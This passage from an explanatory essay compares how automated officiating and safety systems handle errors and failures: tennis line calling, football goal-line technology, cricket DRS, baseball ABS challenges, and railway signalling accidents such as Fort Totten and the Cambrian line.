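Some wrong calls are obvious without measurement. In the fourth set of the Wimbledon quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov on 8 July 2025, the system called "fault" during a rally on a Fritz shot that had landed in, although only a serve can be a fault. RNZ's *I prefer line umpires, says Khachanov, after another Wimbledon error* (2025) reports the All England Club's explanation that Fritz had begun his service motion while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the net, so the system did not detect the start of the point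 and treated a later shot as the serve. The umpire ordered a replay. Khachanov, who lost the match, said afterwards that it was sometimes "scary to let machines do what they want".

The system may well have located the bounce correctly, but it misidentified the type of shot and so applied the wrong lines. An accuracy test with a ball cannon would not have found this problem. Fergus Murphy suspected a similar fault when he overruled the doubles call at Delray Beach.

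The ITF's instructions to review officials cover a missed "out" call and a complete breakdown, but not a false call. Its testing rules, however, list "random or clearly erroneous" fault and out calls among the malfunctions that stop play or lead to a replay, and they mention a "Cancel" signal that the booth can send to the court. So officials can set aside a call that is obviously a malfunction, but they must accept one that merely looks wrong.

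The term "clearly erroneous" is not defined, and the category covers only calls of "fault" or "out". In the Madrid disputes, if the players were right, the system had failed to call balls that were out. The same list has an entry for a missing call on which the umpire intervenes, but it does not distinguish a ball that the system failed to track from one that it measured as in. An umpire who is certain that a ball was long therefore has some reason to intervene immediately. Once a player has protested, it is too late, at least if the rule for overruling line judges applies.

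The replay was fairer to Fritz and Khachanov than the one two days earlier had been to Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, who should have won her point because her opponent's shot had landed out. In Fritz and Khachanov's match, the false "fault" call interrupted a rally that either player could still have won. The replay took away any advantage one of them had built up in the rally, but no official could have reliably measured that advantage.

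### Wimbledon's video review in 2026

In 2026, a year after its line-calling failures, Wimbledon introduced video review on six show courts, but players still cannot contest the automated system's line calls. According to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon* (2026), a singles player can ask for a review of certain judgement calls by the chair umpire, such as whether the ball bounced twice, a player touched the net, or one player hindered another. There is no limit on the number of requests.

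The difference makes sense when the ball is close to the line, because slow-motion footage can easily show a second bounce that the umpire missed but can't reliably show a gap of 3 millimetres. That reason doesn't apply to a ball that lands well beyond the baseline, which ordinary footage shows clearly.

The club also put "out" and "fault" signals on the scoreboards of every court, because spectators had struggled to hear the recorded voice. The signals help when the loudspeakers fail or the crowd is noisy. But the boards show nothing for a good ball, so nobody can tell from a blank board whether the ball was good or the system failed to track it.

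### Limits and audits

A player who loses a point to an electronic error does not get it back. The ITF deals with such errors after the match, through the company that makes and runs the system. According to the ITF's *New Classification Tiers For Electronic Line Calling Systems* (2025), the ITF's test rules divide systems into three classes, and the top one, Gold, is for elite events such as the Grand Slams and the main tours.

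Besides the discrepancy limits, a Gold system must correctly call every ball that lands within 100 millimetres of the line, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. A live system may miss or miscall no more than one ball in 12 hours of operation. If matches last two hours, a 64-match tournament takes 128 hours, and the limit allows ten such mistakes. For a review system, the limit is one in 120 hours.

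Organisers can also ask for an accuracy check on site, usually before play starts, and this is the test that might have settled Zverev's suspicion about Madrid. The company fires ten balls at each of three places that the review official chooses, and a high-speed camera records where they land. The score is

10 × (average discrepancy in millimetres + shots more than 10 mm off + wrong decisions) / √(number of shots).

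A score below 10 passes. Otherwise the company fires at least ten more balls at a fourth place. Suppose that after 30 shots the average discrepancy is 3 millimetres, two shots are off by more than 10 millimetres, and one decision is wrong. The score is 10.95, so the test continues. If the next ten balls add no faults and the average stays the same, the score falls to 9.49 and the system passes. The check is therefore more lenient than the written requirements, which allow no wrong decisions outside the tolerance and no discrepancy above 10 millimetres.

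The reliability audit looks for mistakes in real matches. The company supplies a file with the time and position of every bounce the system detected, and video from one end of the court. The auditors examine two matches. They pass a Gold system if they find no missed or incorrect calls and fail it if they find two or more. If they find one, they examine two more matches, and any further mistake fails the system. A ball that landed in but that the system did not detect counts as a missed call, so the audit can find abstentions that nobody noticed on court.

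The audit has weaknesses. The auditors count a call as incorrect only when it was clearly wrong, because video from one end can't settle a close one. Before the matches are selected, the company also declares which ones have unsuitable data, and the tournament remains eligible as long as those are no more than half. Two matches are also a small sample. If matches last two hours and mistakes occur at random, a system that makes three times as many mistakes as the limit allows will pass about half the time.

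### What the fault scores count

During a tournament, the review official also keeps a log of malfunctions, each of which has a score in points. A Gold system's points limit for the tournament is twice the number of complete matches in which officials used it, so the limit for 64 matches is 128 points.

| Fault | Points each time | Number that exceeds 128 |
|---|---|---|
| A fault gives the point to the wrong player | 50 | 3 |
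| Main and spare systems both give no result | 20 | 7 |
| Clearly erroneous "fault" or "out" call | 10 | 13 |
| Missing or late call, and the umpire intervenes | 10 | 13 |
| Late call, and the umpire does not intervene | 2.5 | 52 |

Three wrongly awarded points score 150 and break the limit, while six occasions with no result score 120 and stay within it. A wrong point therefore counts two and a half times as much as no result. It should count for more, because players can replay a point that has no result, but the ratio is low. By Chow's rule, a company that cared only about its score would have the system withhold a result only when the system's best answer had more than a 40% chance of giving the point to the wrong player. A long stoppage scores far more than either. After the first half-hour, an outage that stops play scores 100 for every further 15 minutes, so an hour without the system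 breaks the limit for the whole tournament.

The scores measure how much trouble officials recorded, adjusted for the number of matches. A wrong point scores 50 whether it comes at 40–0 in the first game or at set point. Errors that nobody notices score nothing. The scores also don't settle a dispute like Rybakina's, because the 50 points apply only if officials accept that the wrong player won the point, and they never will if their only evidence is the system's own measurement.

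When a system exceeds its limit, the body that runs or sanctions the tournament passes the log to the committee that classifies these systems. The committee notifies the company that it intends to record a "strike", and the company has two weeks to show that the cause was outside its control. A tournament can produce at most one strike, however serious the failure, and the company can have a strike removed by showing that it has fixed the fault. Three active strikes suspend the system's classification, which may make it ineligible for some events. The governing bodies can see the record of strikes, while the public sees only whether the system is still on the ITF's list. The company may appeal against a strike to a panel that excludes everyone involved in the original decision, but players have no equivalent right to appeal against the system's calls.

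## Football, cricket and baseball: when the human decision is the default

When a live line-calling system in tennis makes no call, the umpire has no earlier decision to fall back on. In football, cricket and baseball, a referee or umpire decides first and a machine is used to correct mistakes. The human decision is the default, as it still is in tennis wherever line judges make the calls. In principle, a failed machine then leaves the players no worse off than if it had never been installed, provided the officials keep deciding as though it were not there. The officials in a 2020 Premier League match did not do this.

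### Football: a signal to the referee's watch

A goal counts only when the whole ball has crossed the goal line. Goal-line technology tracks the ball with cameras and sends a signal when this happens. Under the International Football Association Board's (IFAB) *Laws of the Game*, the signal goes to the referee's watch, as a vibration and a visual message, or to the referee's earpiece. It may also go to the room where the video assistant referee (VAR) watches match footage. FIFA, football's world governing body, says the signal reaches the officials within one second, so play doesn't have to stop.

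If the ball has not crossed, the watch does nothing. It also does nothing if the cameras have lost the ball.

On 17 June 2020 Aston Villa played Sheffield United at Villa Park. In the 42nd minute the Villa goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, fumbled a free kick from Oliver Norwood and carried the ball over his own line. Sheffield United's players appealed for a goal. The referee, Michael Oliver, pointed to his watch, which had not signalled a goal. Play went on and the match finished 0–0.

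Hawk-Eye, which runs the system, confirmed in a statement quoted in The Independent's *Hawk-Eye blames freak 'occlusion' for goal-line technology error* that Nyland had carried the ball over the line. The Premier League's *MW30 VAR review* (2020) gives the company's explanation that Nyland, a defender and the goalpost had hidden the ball from the seven cameras covering that goal. Hawk-Eye said it had never seen so much obstruction in over 9,000 matches. A Premier League season has 380 matches, so one such failure in 9,000 would occur about once every 24 seasons, and the officials had good reason to trust the watch. But the system had failed to locate the ball, rather than finding it short of the line, and the officials received no warning of this.

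Oliver could have given the goal himself if he or his assistant had seen it. The assistant did not flag, and Sky Sports' *Sheffield United 'ghost goal'* inferred that he had no clear view either. The VAR, Paul Tierney, did have the footage. Professional Game Match Officials Limited (PGMOL), the body responsible for the referees, confirmed after the match that the protocol allowed the VAR to check goal situations. It said he chose not to intervene because the on-field officials had received no signal and the situation was unique.

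This is a poor reason, because the lack of a signal was evidence against a goal only if the system was tracking the ball, and a replay would have been a quick way to find out. Sheffield United's manager, Chris Wilder, wanted someone in the video room to "show a bit of courage", though he conceded that an official might hesitate when seven cameras had detected nothing. Time was not much of an obstacle. Wilder recalled waiting for what he put at ten minutes at Tottenham the year before while officials decided whether a player's toe was offside.

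PGMOL did not plan to make VARs check every goal-line incident in future. Sky Sports noted that VARs already check every goal. They therefore review any goal that the system awards by mistake, but review one that it misses only if they think to look. Requiring a check whenever the ball comes close to the line and no signal follows would remove that difference. Most checks would take a few seconds, and play could continue meanwhile.

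The system could also send the video room a message when it can't calculate the ball's position. It needs several camera angles to do that, which is why, according to Sky Sports, nobody could produce the usual animation of the incident. Players crowd the goalmouth at most corners, so there would be many such messages, but a VAR can dismiss one without interrupting anybody.

Under the Laws, the referee must test the technology before the match. If it does not work as the testing manual requires, the referee must not use it and must report the fault. This rule did not apply at Villa Park, because the system had passed its test and Hawk-Eye said it had remained functional throughout.

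Video review has a simpler fallback. The VAR protocol requires the referee to make a decision as if there were no VAR, and that decision changes only if the footage shows a clear and obvious error. If the video link fails, the referee's decision stands, and the failure does not in principle invalidate the match. The same rule would have worked well at Villa Park if Oliver had been able to see the ball. But a referee who has relied on a watch for years may have stopped making his own goal-line decisions.

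### Cricket: a band in which the umpire's decision stands

In cricket, the bowler tries to hit three wooden stumps behind the batter. If the ball hits the batter's body without touching the bat and would otherwise have hit the stumps, the batter can be out "leg before wicket", or lbw. The umpire therefore has to predict where the ball would have gone. The decision also depends on where the ball bounced and where it struck the batter.

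Under the Decision Review System (DRS), a batter can ask for a review of an "out" decision, and the fielding captain can ask for a review of a "not out". Either must do so within 15 seconds by making a T sign with the forearms. A third umpire then uses video and ball-tracking technology, which projects the ball's path past the batter. Each side is allowed a limited number of unsuccessful reviews per innings.

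For an lbw, the tracking system reports where the ball bounced, where it struck the batter and whether it would have hit the stumps. The International Cricket Council's protocol, *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*, treats the bounce as a matter of fact, decided by the position of the ball's centre. The other two questions have a marginal category called "umpire's call", in which the original decision stands.

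The result for the stumps is "hitting" if the centre of the ball would have passed inside the wicket zone. It is "umpire's call" if the ball would have touched the wicket with its centre outside the zone, and "missing" if the ball would not have touched the wicket. A review changes "not out" to "out" only if the result is "hitting", and "out" to "not out" only if the result is "missing". The same half-a-ball margin applies to where the ball struck the batter, with a variation for batters who made no genuine attempt to play a shot.

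The zone once stopped at the bottom of the bails, the small pieces of wood that rest on top of the stumps. Muthu (2021), in *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*, reported that the ICC had extended it to the top of the bails, which made it easier to overturn a "not out" on a high ball. The ICC redefined the zone as the actual outline of the stumps and bails for Test matches in June 2025 and for one-day and Twenty20 internationals that July.

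A cricket ball is about 7.2 centimetres across, so its centre is 3.6 centimetres from its surface. Suppose a ball passes every other test, and tracking projects it close to the outer edge of the leg stump.

| Projected centre of the ball | Result | If the umpire said "out" | If the umpire said "not out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm inside the edge | Hitting | Out | Out |
| 2 cm outside the edge | Umpire's call | Out | Not out |
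| 4 cm outside the edge | Missing | Not out | Not out |

In the middle row, 1.6 centimetres of the ball would have hit the stump.

The batter's distance from the stumps also matters, because a small tracking error grows as the projection gets longer. If the ball struck the batter 300 centimetres or more from the stumps, a "not out" stands even when the projection is "hitting". It also stands between 250 and 300 centimetres if the ball had travelled less than 40 centimetres since bouncing, because the cameras have then recorded little of its new path. *Umpire's Call explained* gives the example of Aaron Finch, who was struck 290 centimetres from the stumps. If he had been struck 10 centimetres further away, the tracking could not have overturned a "not out".

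### Can the same ball be out and not out?

People complain about the middle row of the table. The Herald's *ICC to stick with DRS umpire's call despite concerns* described the objection in 2021 that one batter survives a ball that would have clipped the stumps, while another is out to the same ball because the umpire had given it out. *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks* recounts that Virat Kohli, then India's captain, wanted the batter to be out if any part of the ball would have hit the stumps.

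The ICC's cricket committee kept the band. Its chairman, Anil Kumble, said DRS existed to correct clear errors while leaving the umpire in charge, since the technology has to predict the ball's path. Other supporters say umpires have always given batters the benefit of the doubt.

Kumble's reply is a good argument for having some band, but it doesn't explain this one. Suppose, for illustration, that the projection has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1.5 centimetres. If tracking shows 3.5 centimetres of the ball hitting the stump, there is about a 1% chance that the ball would have missed, but a "not out" still stands. If tracking shows the ball missing by a millimetre, there is a 47% chance that it would have hit, but the review still reverses an "out". Reversing a "not out" therefore requires near certainty that the ball would have hit, while reversing an "out" requires little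 more than an even chance that it would have missed. That looks much more like giving the batter the benefit of the doubt than like a rule that only the umpire's clear errors should be reversed.

A better defence is that the umpire's decision is evidence. If two balls have the same projection, but an umpire with a good view thought one was hitting and the other was missing, the first is more likely to have been hitting. How much weight the decision deserves depends on how good the umpire is. On the same 1.5-centimetre assumption, the ball in the middle row has an 86% chance of hitting. If the umpire's errors are independent of the machine's, a "not out" should outweigh that only when umpires judge such balls correctly more than 86% of the time, which is hard to do when the ball clips the edge of a stump. If the machine's typical error is 5 centimetres, the chance of hitting falls to 63%,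 and the umpire's opinion could reasonably decide the outcome. A band that widened steadily with distance would fit this argument better than a fixed band with a cut-off at 300 centimetres.

A change in 2025 weakened the defence. Suppose the umpire gives a batter out caught, believing that the ball touched the bat, and the replay shows that it didn't. The third umpire then checks for lbw. Under the older protocol, that check proceeded as if the umpire had said "not out". Now, according to Cricket Pakistan's *ICC enforces key changes to playing conditions in all formats*, the original "out" stands if the projection is umpire's call. The default for the lbw decision therefore comes from the umpire's mistaken judgement that the batter hit the ball, which is no evidence that the ball would have hit the stumps.

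The Indian Premier League also applies umpire's call to high full tosses, which are illegal deliveries that reach the batter above the waist without bouncing. In April 2026 Tilak Varma asked for a review of one that tracking measured at 1.03 metres, exactly the limit on file for him. Outlook India's *GT Vs MI, IPL 2026* (2026) explained that the umpire's decision stood because the measurement favoured neither side.

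### When cricket's technology fails

If the third umpire can't decide with a high degree of confidence, he reports the replays as "inconclusive" and the on-field umpire's decision stands. He isn't allowed to give probabilities. If some or all of the technology is unavailable, he tells the on-field umpire and passes on any facts he can still establish. The on-field umpire then decides again from those facts and his own memory of the ball.

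The protocol also determines whether a team keeps its review when the technology does not settle the question. The team keeps it when the result is umpire's call, but loses it when the equipment worked and the evidence was inconclusive. If the equipment failed, the match referee may give the review back, unless the remaining technology could still have produced the right decision. Taking away a review because the evidence was inconclusive seems harsh, but it discourages players from asking for reviews in the hope that something turns up.

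Correcting a decision doesn't always undo its effects. On the last ball of Punjab Kings' innings against Mumbai Indians in May 2026, the umpire gave Vishnu Vinod out lbw and a review reversed the decision. Punjab still lost the chance of a single, because the ball is dead from the moment an umpire gives a batter out. Ravichandran Ashwin, a former India bowler, called for a new rule, according to Free Press Journal's *'This Rule Needs To Change ASAP!'* (2026). Such a rule would be hard to write, because fielders have no reason to chase the ball once a batter is given out, so nobody can say afterwards whether the batters would have completed the run. If the umpire let play finish before giving a doubtful "out", officials could see whether they did, much as a review official in tennis can now correct a missed call after a rally.

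### Baseball: the players decide when to ask

In baseball, the umpire behind home plate judges every pitch the batter doesn't swing at. The pitch is a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Since the start of the 2026 season, players in Major League Baseball (MLB) have been able to check these calls against the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS). According to MLB (2025), the system uses twelve Hawk-Eye cameras around the field.

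The machine's zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide. It runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or about 19.4 to 38.5 inches off the ground for a six-foot batter. The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. Baseball has no equivalent of cricket's umpire's call, so a tenth of an inch is enough to reverse a decision. This difference is reasonable, since the pitch did pass the plate and the system doesn't have to predict where it would have gone. The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto says umpires still dislike being overruled by such small margins.

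According to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, by tapping a cap or helmet within about two seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call. A team that has none left at the start of an extra inning receives one. In the spring of 2025 there were about four challenges a game, averaging 13.8 seconds each, so they added about a minute per game.

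The player must decide without help whether to challenge a call. The umpire refuses a challenge if a teammate or coach prompted it, clubs may not run their own tracking systems, and the league delays the public pitch data. If a team could see the measurements first, it would challenge only calls it knew were wrong, and the machine would in effect be calling most of the pitches that mattered.

MLB also tried having the machine call every pitch in the minor leagues, but players and fans preferred challenges. Full automation produced more walks and longer games, and it would have ended "framing", the catcher's skill of receiving a pitch so it looks like a strike.

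### Why 54% is not the umpires' error rate

Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, an average of 4.35 a game, and 5,686 of them (54%) succeeded, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players choose to challenge the calls that look wrong, so this rate doesn't mean that umpires get more than half of all their calls wrong.

In the 2025 spring trial, players challenged 2.6% of called pitches, or 4.1 a game, which implies about 160 called pitches a game. If games in 2026 had a similar number, players challenged about 2.7% of called pitches and had about 1.5% overturned. By the machine's measurements, umpires therefore got at least 1.5% of calls wrong, and the true rate must be higher because players let some errors go. If umpires missed 5% of called pitches, challenges corrected about three errors in ten, and if they missed 10%, about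 one in seven.

Some of these errors also reflect different definitions of the strike zone. The zone that umpires had been calling was more rounded than the machine's and reached down to 24.2% of the batter's height, which is two inches below the machine's lower limit for a six-foot batter. An umpire who calls a strike there may have seen the pitch correctly.

Comparisons between umpires have the same problem. Players overturned 66.1% of Andy Fletcher's challenged calls and 42.2% of Jansen Visconti's, but this doesn't show that Fletcher made more mistakes. If an umpire made ten obvious errors, and players challenged all ten and no other calls, his overturn rate would be 100%. If another made forty narrow errors, and players won thirty of sixty challenges, his rate would be 50%, although he made four times as many errors.

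A fair comparison of umpires has to include all their calls, not just the challenged ones. *MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time* (Jacobs, 2026) reported that 78% of challenges to C.B. Bucknor's calls had succeeded by 2 April. The article's stronger evidence against him is a five-year ranking by UmpScorecards, a service that rates umpires, which put him last, with about 254 fewer correct calls than expected.

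Unusually, the machine in baseball also measures the pitches that nobody challenges. OutKick's *How Have MLB Umpires Performed In The ABS Era So Far?* reported that an umpire can ask the operator over the earpiece whether he missed a pitch, even if nobody challenged it. The umpire can learn from the answer, but it doesn't change the call. The limit on challenges therefore restricts which errors get corrected, but the league could still count the rest. Few organisations that rely on complaints to find their errors have such a record to check the complaints against.

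### What a limited supply of challenges finds

The challenges are a good way to find errors. If umpires miss one called pitch in twenty, a random check finds one error per twenty pitches, while more than half of players' challenges find one. Players have a close view and a strong interest in the result. A wrong strike hurts the batter and a wrong ball hurts the pitcher, so someone on the field has a reason to object to any error, unlike the shopper who keeps quiet about being charged too little.

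The limit makes players save their challenges for the calls that matter. Let *p* be the chance that the call is wrong, *V* the value to the team of reversing it and *L* the value of the challenge that the team loses if the call was right. A challenge is worth making when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*).

If a reversal is worth 1 and a challenge is worth 2, the player should be more than 67% sure. With the bases loaded and a reversal worth 6, being 25% sure is enough. On what may be the last pitch of the game, an unused challenge is worth nothing, so the player should challenge if there is any chance of a reversal. The Atlanta manager, Walt Weiss, gave his players the same advice, telling them that the less a pitch matters, the more certain they have to be.

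Over the season, players made about 1,005 challenges in each of the first three innings and won 61% of them. In the ninth they made 1,366 and won 40%. The success rate probably fell because players had less reason to hold back late in games, not because the umpires improved. KTVU's *Robot umpires coming to MLB in 2026 under new challenge system* reports a similar pattern in the top minor league in 2024. Players there challenged 1.6% of first pitches but 8.2% of pitches on a full count, when the next ball or strike usually ends the batter's turn.

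Whether a wrong call is corrected therefore depends partly on how well a team uses its challenges. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of theirs, against 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. By one statistical estimate, Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs over the season from its own and its opponents' challenges, while Cleveland lost 13.4. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times and never challenged a call.

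Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) suggested, half seriously, that the challenge system frees umpires from blame, because a team that has wasted its challenges has only itself to blame for the next bad call. In a game that Bucknor umpired in March, Boston lost both its challenges before the end of the third inning and could not correct his calls for the rest of the game. But it would be strange to hold Boston responsible for any later mistakes, since the umpire would still have made them.

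A larger allowance would catch more errors. In minor-league trials, games averaged 5.8 challenges when each team was given three, and 3.9 when each was given two. MLB chose two largely because most fans surveyed wanted no more than four challenges in a game. Each challenge took under 14 seconds, so the extra two would have added less than half a minute.

### When the baseball system is down, and when it is wrong

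If the system fails to track a challenged pitch, the scoreboard shows "Call Stands", the umpire's call remains and the team keeps its challenge. If the system tracks the pitch but the scoreboard can't show the graphic, the operator tells the umpire the result. If the trouble continues, the umpire tells both managers that he will accept no challenges until the problem is fixed, and the ballpark announces it. According to the league's guide, four of 88,534 cases went untracked in the 2025 spring trial.

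On the scoreboard, "stands" means that the machine has not checked the call, while "confirmed" means that it has and reached the same result. A football referee whose watch stays silent can't tell which of these has happened. Baseball's older video review, which covers decisions such as whether a runner was safe, makes a distinction similar to the scoreboard's. Of 1,294 team challenges in 2026, officials confirmed 243 calls and let another 367 stand for lack of clear evidence.

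The guide has no procedure for a wrong result. On 30 May 2026, in a game between the Athletics and the New York Yankees, the umpire Adam Beck called a strike on a pitch to Tyler Soderstrom, who challenged the call because he thought the pitch was low. AP (2026) reported that the graphic never appeared on the videoboard. After a short delay, Beck announced that the system had confirmed the strike, and the Athletics lost the challenge. The replay on the league's website showed the pitch 0.8 inches below the strike zone.

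The Athletics saw this on a dugout tablet at the end of the inning. Their manager, Mark Kotsay, went to the umpires but couldn't get the challenge back. According to ESPN's *Athletics get wrong end of ABS gaffe against Yankees* (2026), he explained that the umpires had no access to the tablet and knew only what the operator told them through the earpiece. Soderstrom later walked and the Athletics won 6–4, so the mistake did little harm.

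The rule for a blank scoreboard probably made this error harder to catch. Normally the scoreboard shows everyone in the park where the pitch went, and a graphic that contradicted the announcement would draw an immediate protest. Here, people on the field had only the operator's word, so they could not tell that it was wrong. Baseball could require the operator to read out the measured distance as well as the verdict, much as tennis officials check the distance when a review's picture and caption disagree. It could also let umpires restore a lost challenge between innings if the replay shows that the result was wrong. The call on the pitch would stand, but the team would have its challenge for the rest of the game.

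## Railway signalling: stopping trains and falsely clearing them

When baseball's tracking system fails, the umpire makes the call, but a railway can't simply rely on the driver's judgement, because a train often needs more room to stop than its driver can see. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, where two trains collided head-on in 2016, the standard braking distance is 1,000 metres. Railway engineers therefore make stopping the default and try to build equipment that stops trains when it develops a fault, which they call fail-safe design. Stopping is safe only if the signals also hold back the next train, a protection that a car stopping in a traffic lane doesn't have.

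### Why a broken circuit shows a train

A track circuit detects trains on one section of line. A transmitter feeds a small electrical current into the rails at one end, and a receiver picks it up at the other. The section shows as vacant only while the receiver gets enough current. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the section shows as occupied. A power failure or broken wire also cuts off the current, so the section shows as occupied even when it is empty.

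An interlocking is the equipment that prevents signallers from giving trains conflicting permissions. A signaller requests a route, which at Bad Aibling means pressing one button for its start and another for its end. The interlocking checks that the movable rails are in position, the line is free and no other train has a conflicting route. If all these conditions are met, it locks the route and clears the signal; otherwise the signal stays at stop. On the single track at Bad Aibling, the interlocking also stores the permitted direction of travel in a relay that keeps its position without electricity, so a power cut can't erase the permission an oncoming train already has.

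A right-side failure leaves the railway in its safe state, usually with a signal at stop. A wrong-side failure gives a less restrictive indication than it should, such as a clear signal in front of an occupied section. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the Washington Metro's plainer names for these two faults in a track circuit. An "always-reporting block" shows a train that isn't there, and a "non-reporting block" shows no train when there is one.

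A block that always reports a train is technically giving a wrong answer, but the only effect is that a signal doesn't clear, so for the people running the trains it amounts to an abstention. They learn of it quickly because trains stop and drivers call in. A wrong-side failure, which falsely clears a signal, is an error in the full sense, and nobody has an obvious reason to call because traffic keeps moving.

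### Passing a signal that will not clear

British signallers follow a Rule Book published by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). One of its modules, *Failure of, or work on, signalling equipment* (2024), classes a signal as defective if it displays incorrectly or is dark when it should be lit. A driver who comes to a dark signal must assume the most restrictive indication it could have shown, and so must stop if the signal can show stop.

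The driver then speaks to the signaller. In New South Wales, the equivalent rules on RailSafe require drivers to try to contact the signaller whenever a signal at stop doesn't clear within the expected time, and to identify the train and the signal. If satisfied that the train can go, the signaller authorises the driver to pass the signal at caution, slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction. Issue 9 of RSSB's *Passing a signal at danger or an end of authority* allowed signallers to authorise a driver past two successive signals if the same fault was holding both at danger, which avoided a second conversation.

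This procedure works well because the signaller and the driver have different information. The signaller knows which trains should be on the line, and the driver can see whether anything is in the way. If the signaller has forgotten a train, a driver moving at caution may still be able to stop.

None of this helps with a wrong-side failure, because the signal is already showing clear. Once someone notices and reports the fault, the railway takes the equipment out of use until technicians have investigated and tested it. Under the Rule Book, this means that the signaller must not operate it. In the meantime, trains pass the affected signals under the procedure for a failed signal. The rule in effect turns a known wrong decision into no decision, for which the railway already has a fallback. The weak points are detection and testing, and both failed in Washington.

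### Fort Totten, 2009

Shortly before 5 p.m. on 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and rescuers took 52 to hospital.

Metro's control system uses track circuits to locate each train, and sends the train behind it a speed command that keeps the two apart. A train that receives no command stops. The fail-safe design relied on faults removing the track circuit's signal. On the section where the collision happened, the circuit's electronic modules had begun to oscillate by themselves, producing a spurious signal that resembled the real one, so the receiver registered "vacant" even with a train on the rails.

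Train 214 was following another train slowly through congestion when it entered the section. The system stopped detecting it and no longer sent it speed commands, so it halted. Its operator assumed he was waiting for the train ahead to leave the station. Train 112 was running automatically behind him. Its speed command had dropped from 55 mph to 0 at 4:56:41, and its operator told the passengers there was a train in front. Thirty-nine seconds later the command returned to 55 mph and her train accelerated. The collision cut the power 48 seconds after that. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed.

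Halting train 214 was the safe response to a missing command, but it left the train where the system could not detect it. The operator of train 112 knew there had been a train ahead. She received a new command of 55 mph, as she would have if that train had moved off.

The circuit had been failing for five days. According to the NTSB synopsis quoted by IEEE Spectrum, it began wrongly showing "vacant" on 17 June, after workers replaced one of its components and increased the transmitter's power. Train operators did not report a problem, because speed commands also drop when the system is keeping trains apart. Most trains were presumably moving fast enough to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again.

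Metro had already had a warning in 2005, when trains twice came close to colliding near Rosslyn station after a track circuit failed to detect stopped trains. Archived data later showed that the circuit had been faulty since at least 1988. Metro developed a better test for its circuits and issued bulletins requiring technicians to use it. But none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the Fort Totten collision was familiar with the test. If the crews had used it after their work at Fort Totten, they would have found that the circuit there was not detecting trains.

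Everyday right-side failures may also have contributed, because people who regularly see false trains may understandably treat an odd display as routine. The NTSB found that managers had given control system malfunctions low priority, which probably affected how technicians, controllers and train operators responded to them. An example of a controller's screen in its report shows two circuits between Fort Totten and the next station falsely indicating trains.

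A better alarm need not depend on the faulty circuit. A train can't leave one section of track without entering another, so software could alert controllers whenever a train disappears between sections. It would have to filter out very brief disappearances, or controllers would soon ignore it. Five days of passing trains would have given such an alarm repeated chances to detect the fault. The NTSB also sent recommendations to six other American transit systems that used the same make of module.

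### The Cambrian line, 2017

Unlike a track circuit, which stops trains when it fails, signalling software in Wales failed in a way that let them continue. Since 2011 the Cambrian Coast line has used a pilot version of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which replaces lineside signals with a display in the driver's cab. The display shows how far the train may go and how fast, including any temporary speed restrictions.

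On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran without those speed restrictions. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, according to the summary of *Report 17/2019* (2019) by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. Nobody was hurt. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, slides from Network Rail, the company that runs the track, explains that the data had not loaded when the signalling computer restarted automatically the previous evening. A screen still showed the restrictions as ready for transmission.

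The low limit was meant to give people time to get off the crossing. Suppose a person can see 200 metres along the track. A train at 30 km/h takes 24 seconds to cover that distance, and one at 80 km/h takes 9.

A track circuit that receives no signal indicates that a train is present, whereas the Cambrian system let trains run at normal speed when it had no restrictions to send. An empty list, like the blank "deductions" field on a scanned remittance slip, could mean either that there was nothing to report or that the information was missing. The designers could have made the computer send an explicit "no restrictions" message and made trains run slowly if they received neither that message nor a list. The screen made things worse because it evidently did not show what the system was sending, so signallers who checked it would have seen apparent confirmation that all was well.

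A driver discovered the failure. RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 20 October 2017* (2018), records that he mentioned the missing restrictions while talking to the signaller. Modern Railways reported that the restrictions were long-standing, so a driver who knew the line could notice that they had gone. The loss of a restriction imposed the day before would have been much harder to notice, because fewer drivers would have known to expect it.

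The RAIB recommended a process that defines the railway's own part in checking safety-critical software, including the evidence it should demand from suppliers. Network Rail has reported completing its work on this. The rail regulator closed two of the recommendations in March 2024, according to *RAIB Report*, a letter to the investigators (Stewart, 2024).

### Bad Aibling, 2016

At Bad Aibling the equipment worked properly and a person bypassed it. On the morning of 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided on the single-track line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, the next station to the east, where they were due to pass each other. Eleven people died in the collision and a twelfth died two months later.

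The official investigation, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), reconstructed what the dispatcher did. The dispatcher, the German equivalent of a signaller, controlled three stations from one panel.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Between about 06:29 and 06:38 | The dispatcher set a route for the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor, too early, and forgot it |
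| From 06:39 | He tried to clear the signal for the eastbound train at Bad Aibling, but it stayed at stop |
| 06:43 | He used a substitute signal to send the eastbound train past it |
| 06:45 | He used another at the next signal, and the westbound train left Kolbermoor on a clear signal |
| 06:46:20 | He made an emergency call, which did not reach the trains |
| 06:47:02 | The trains collided |

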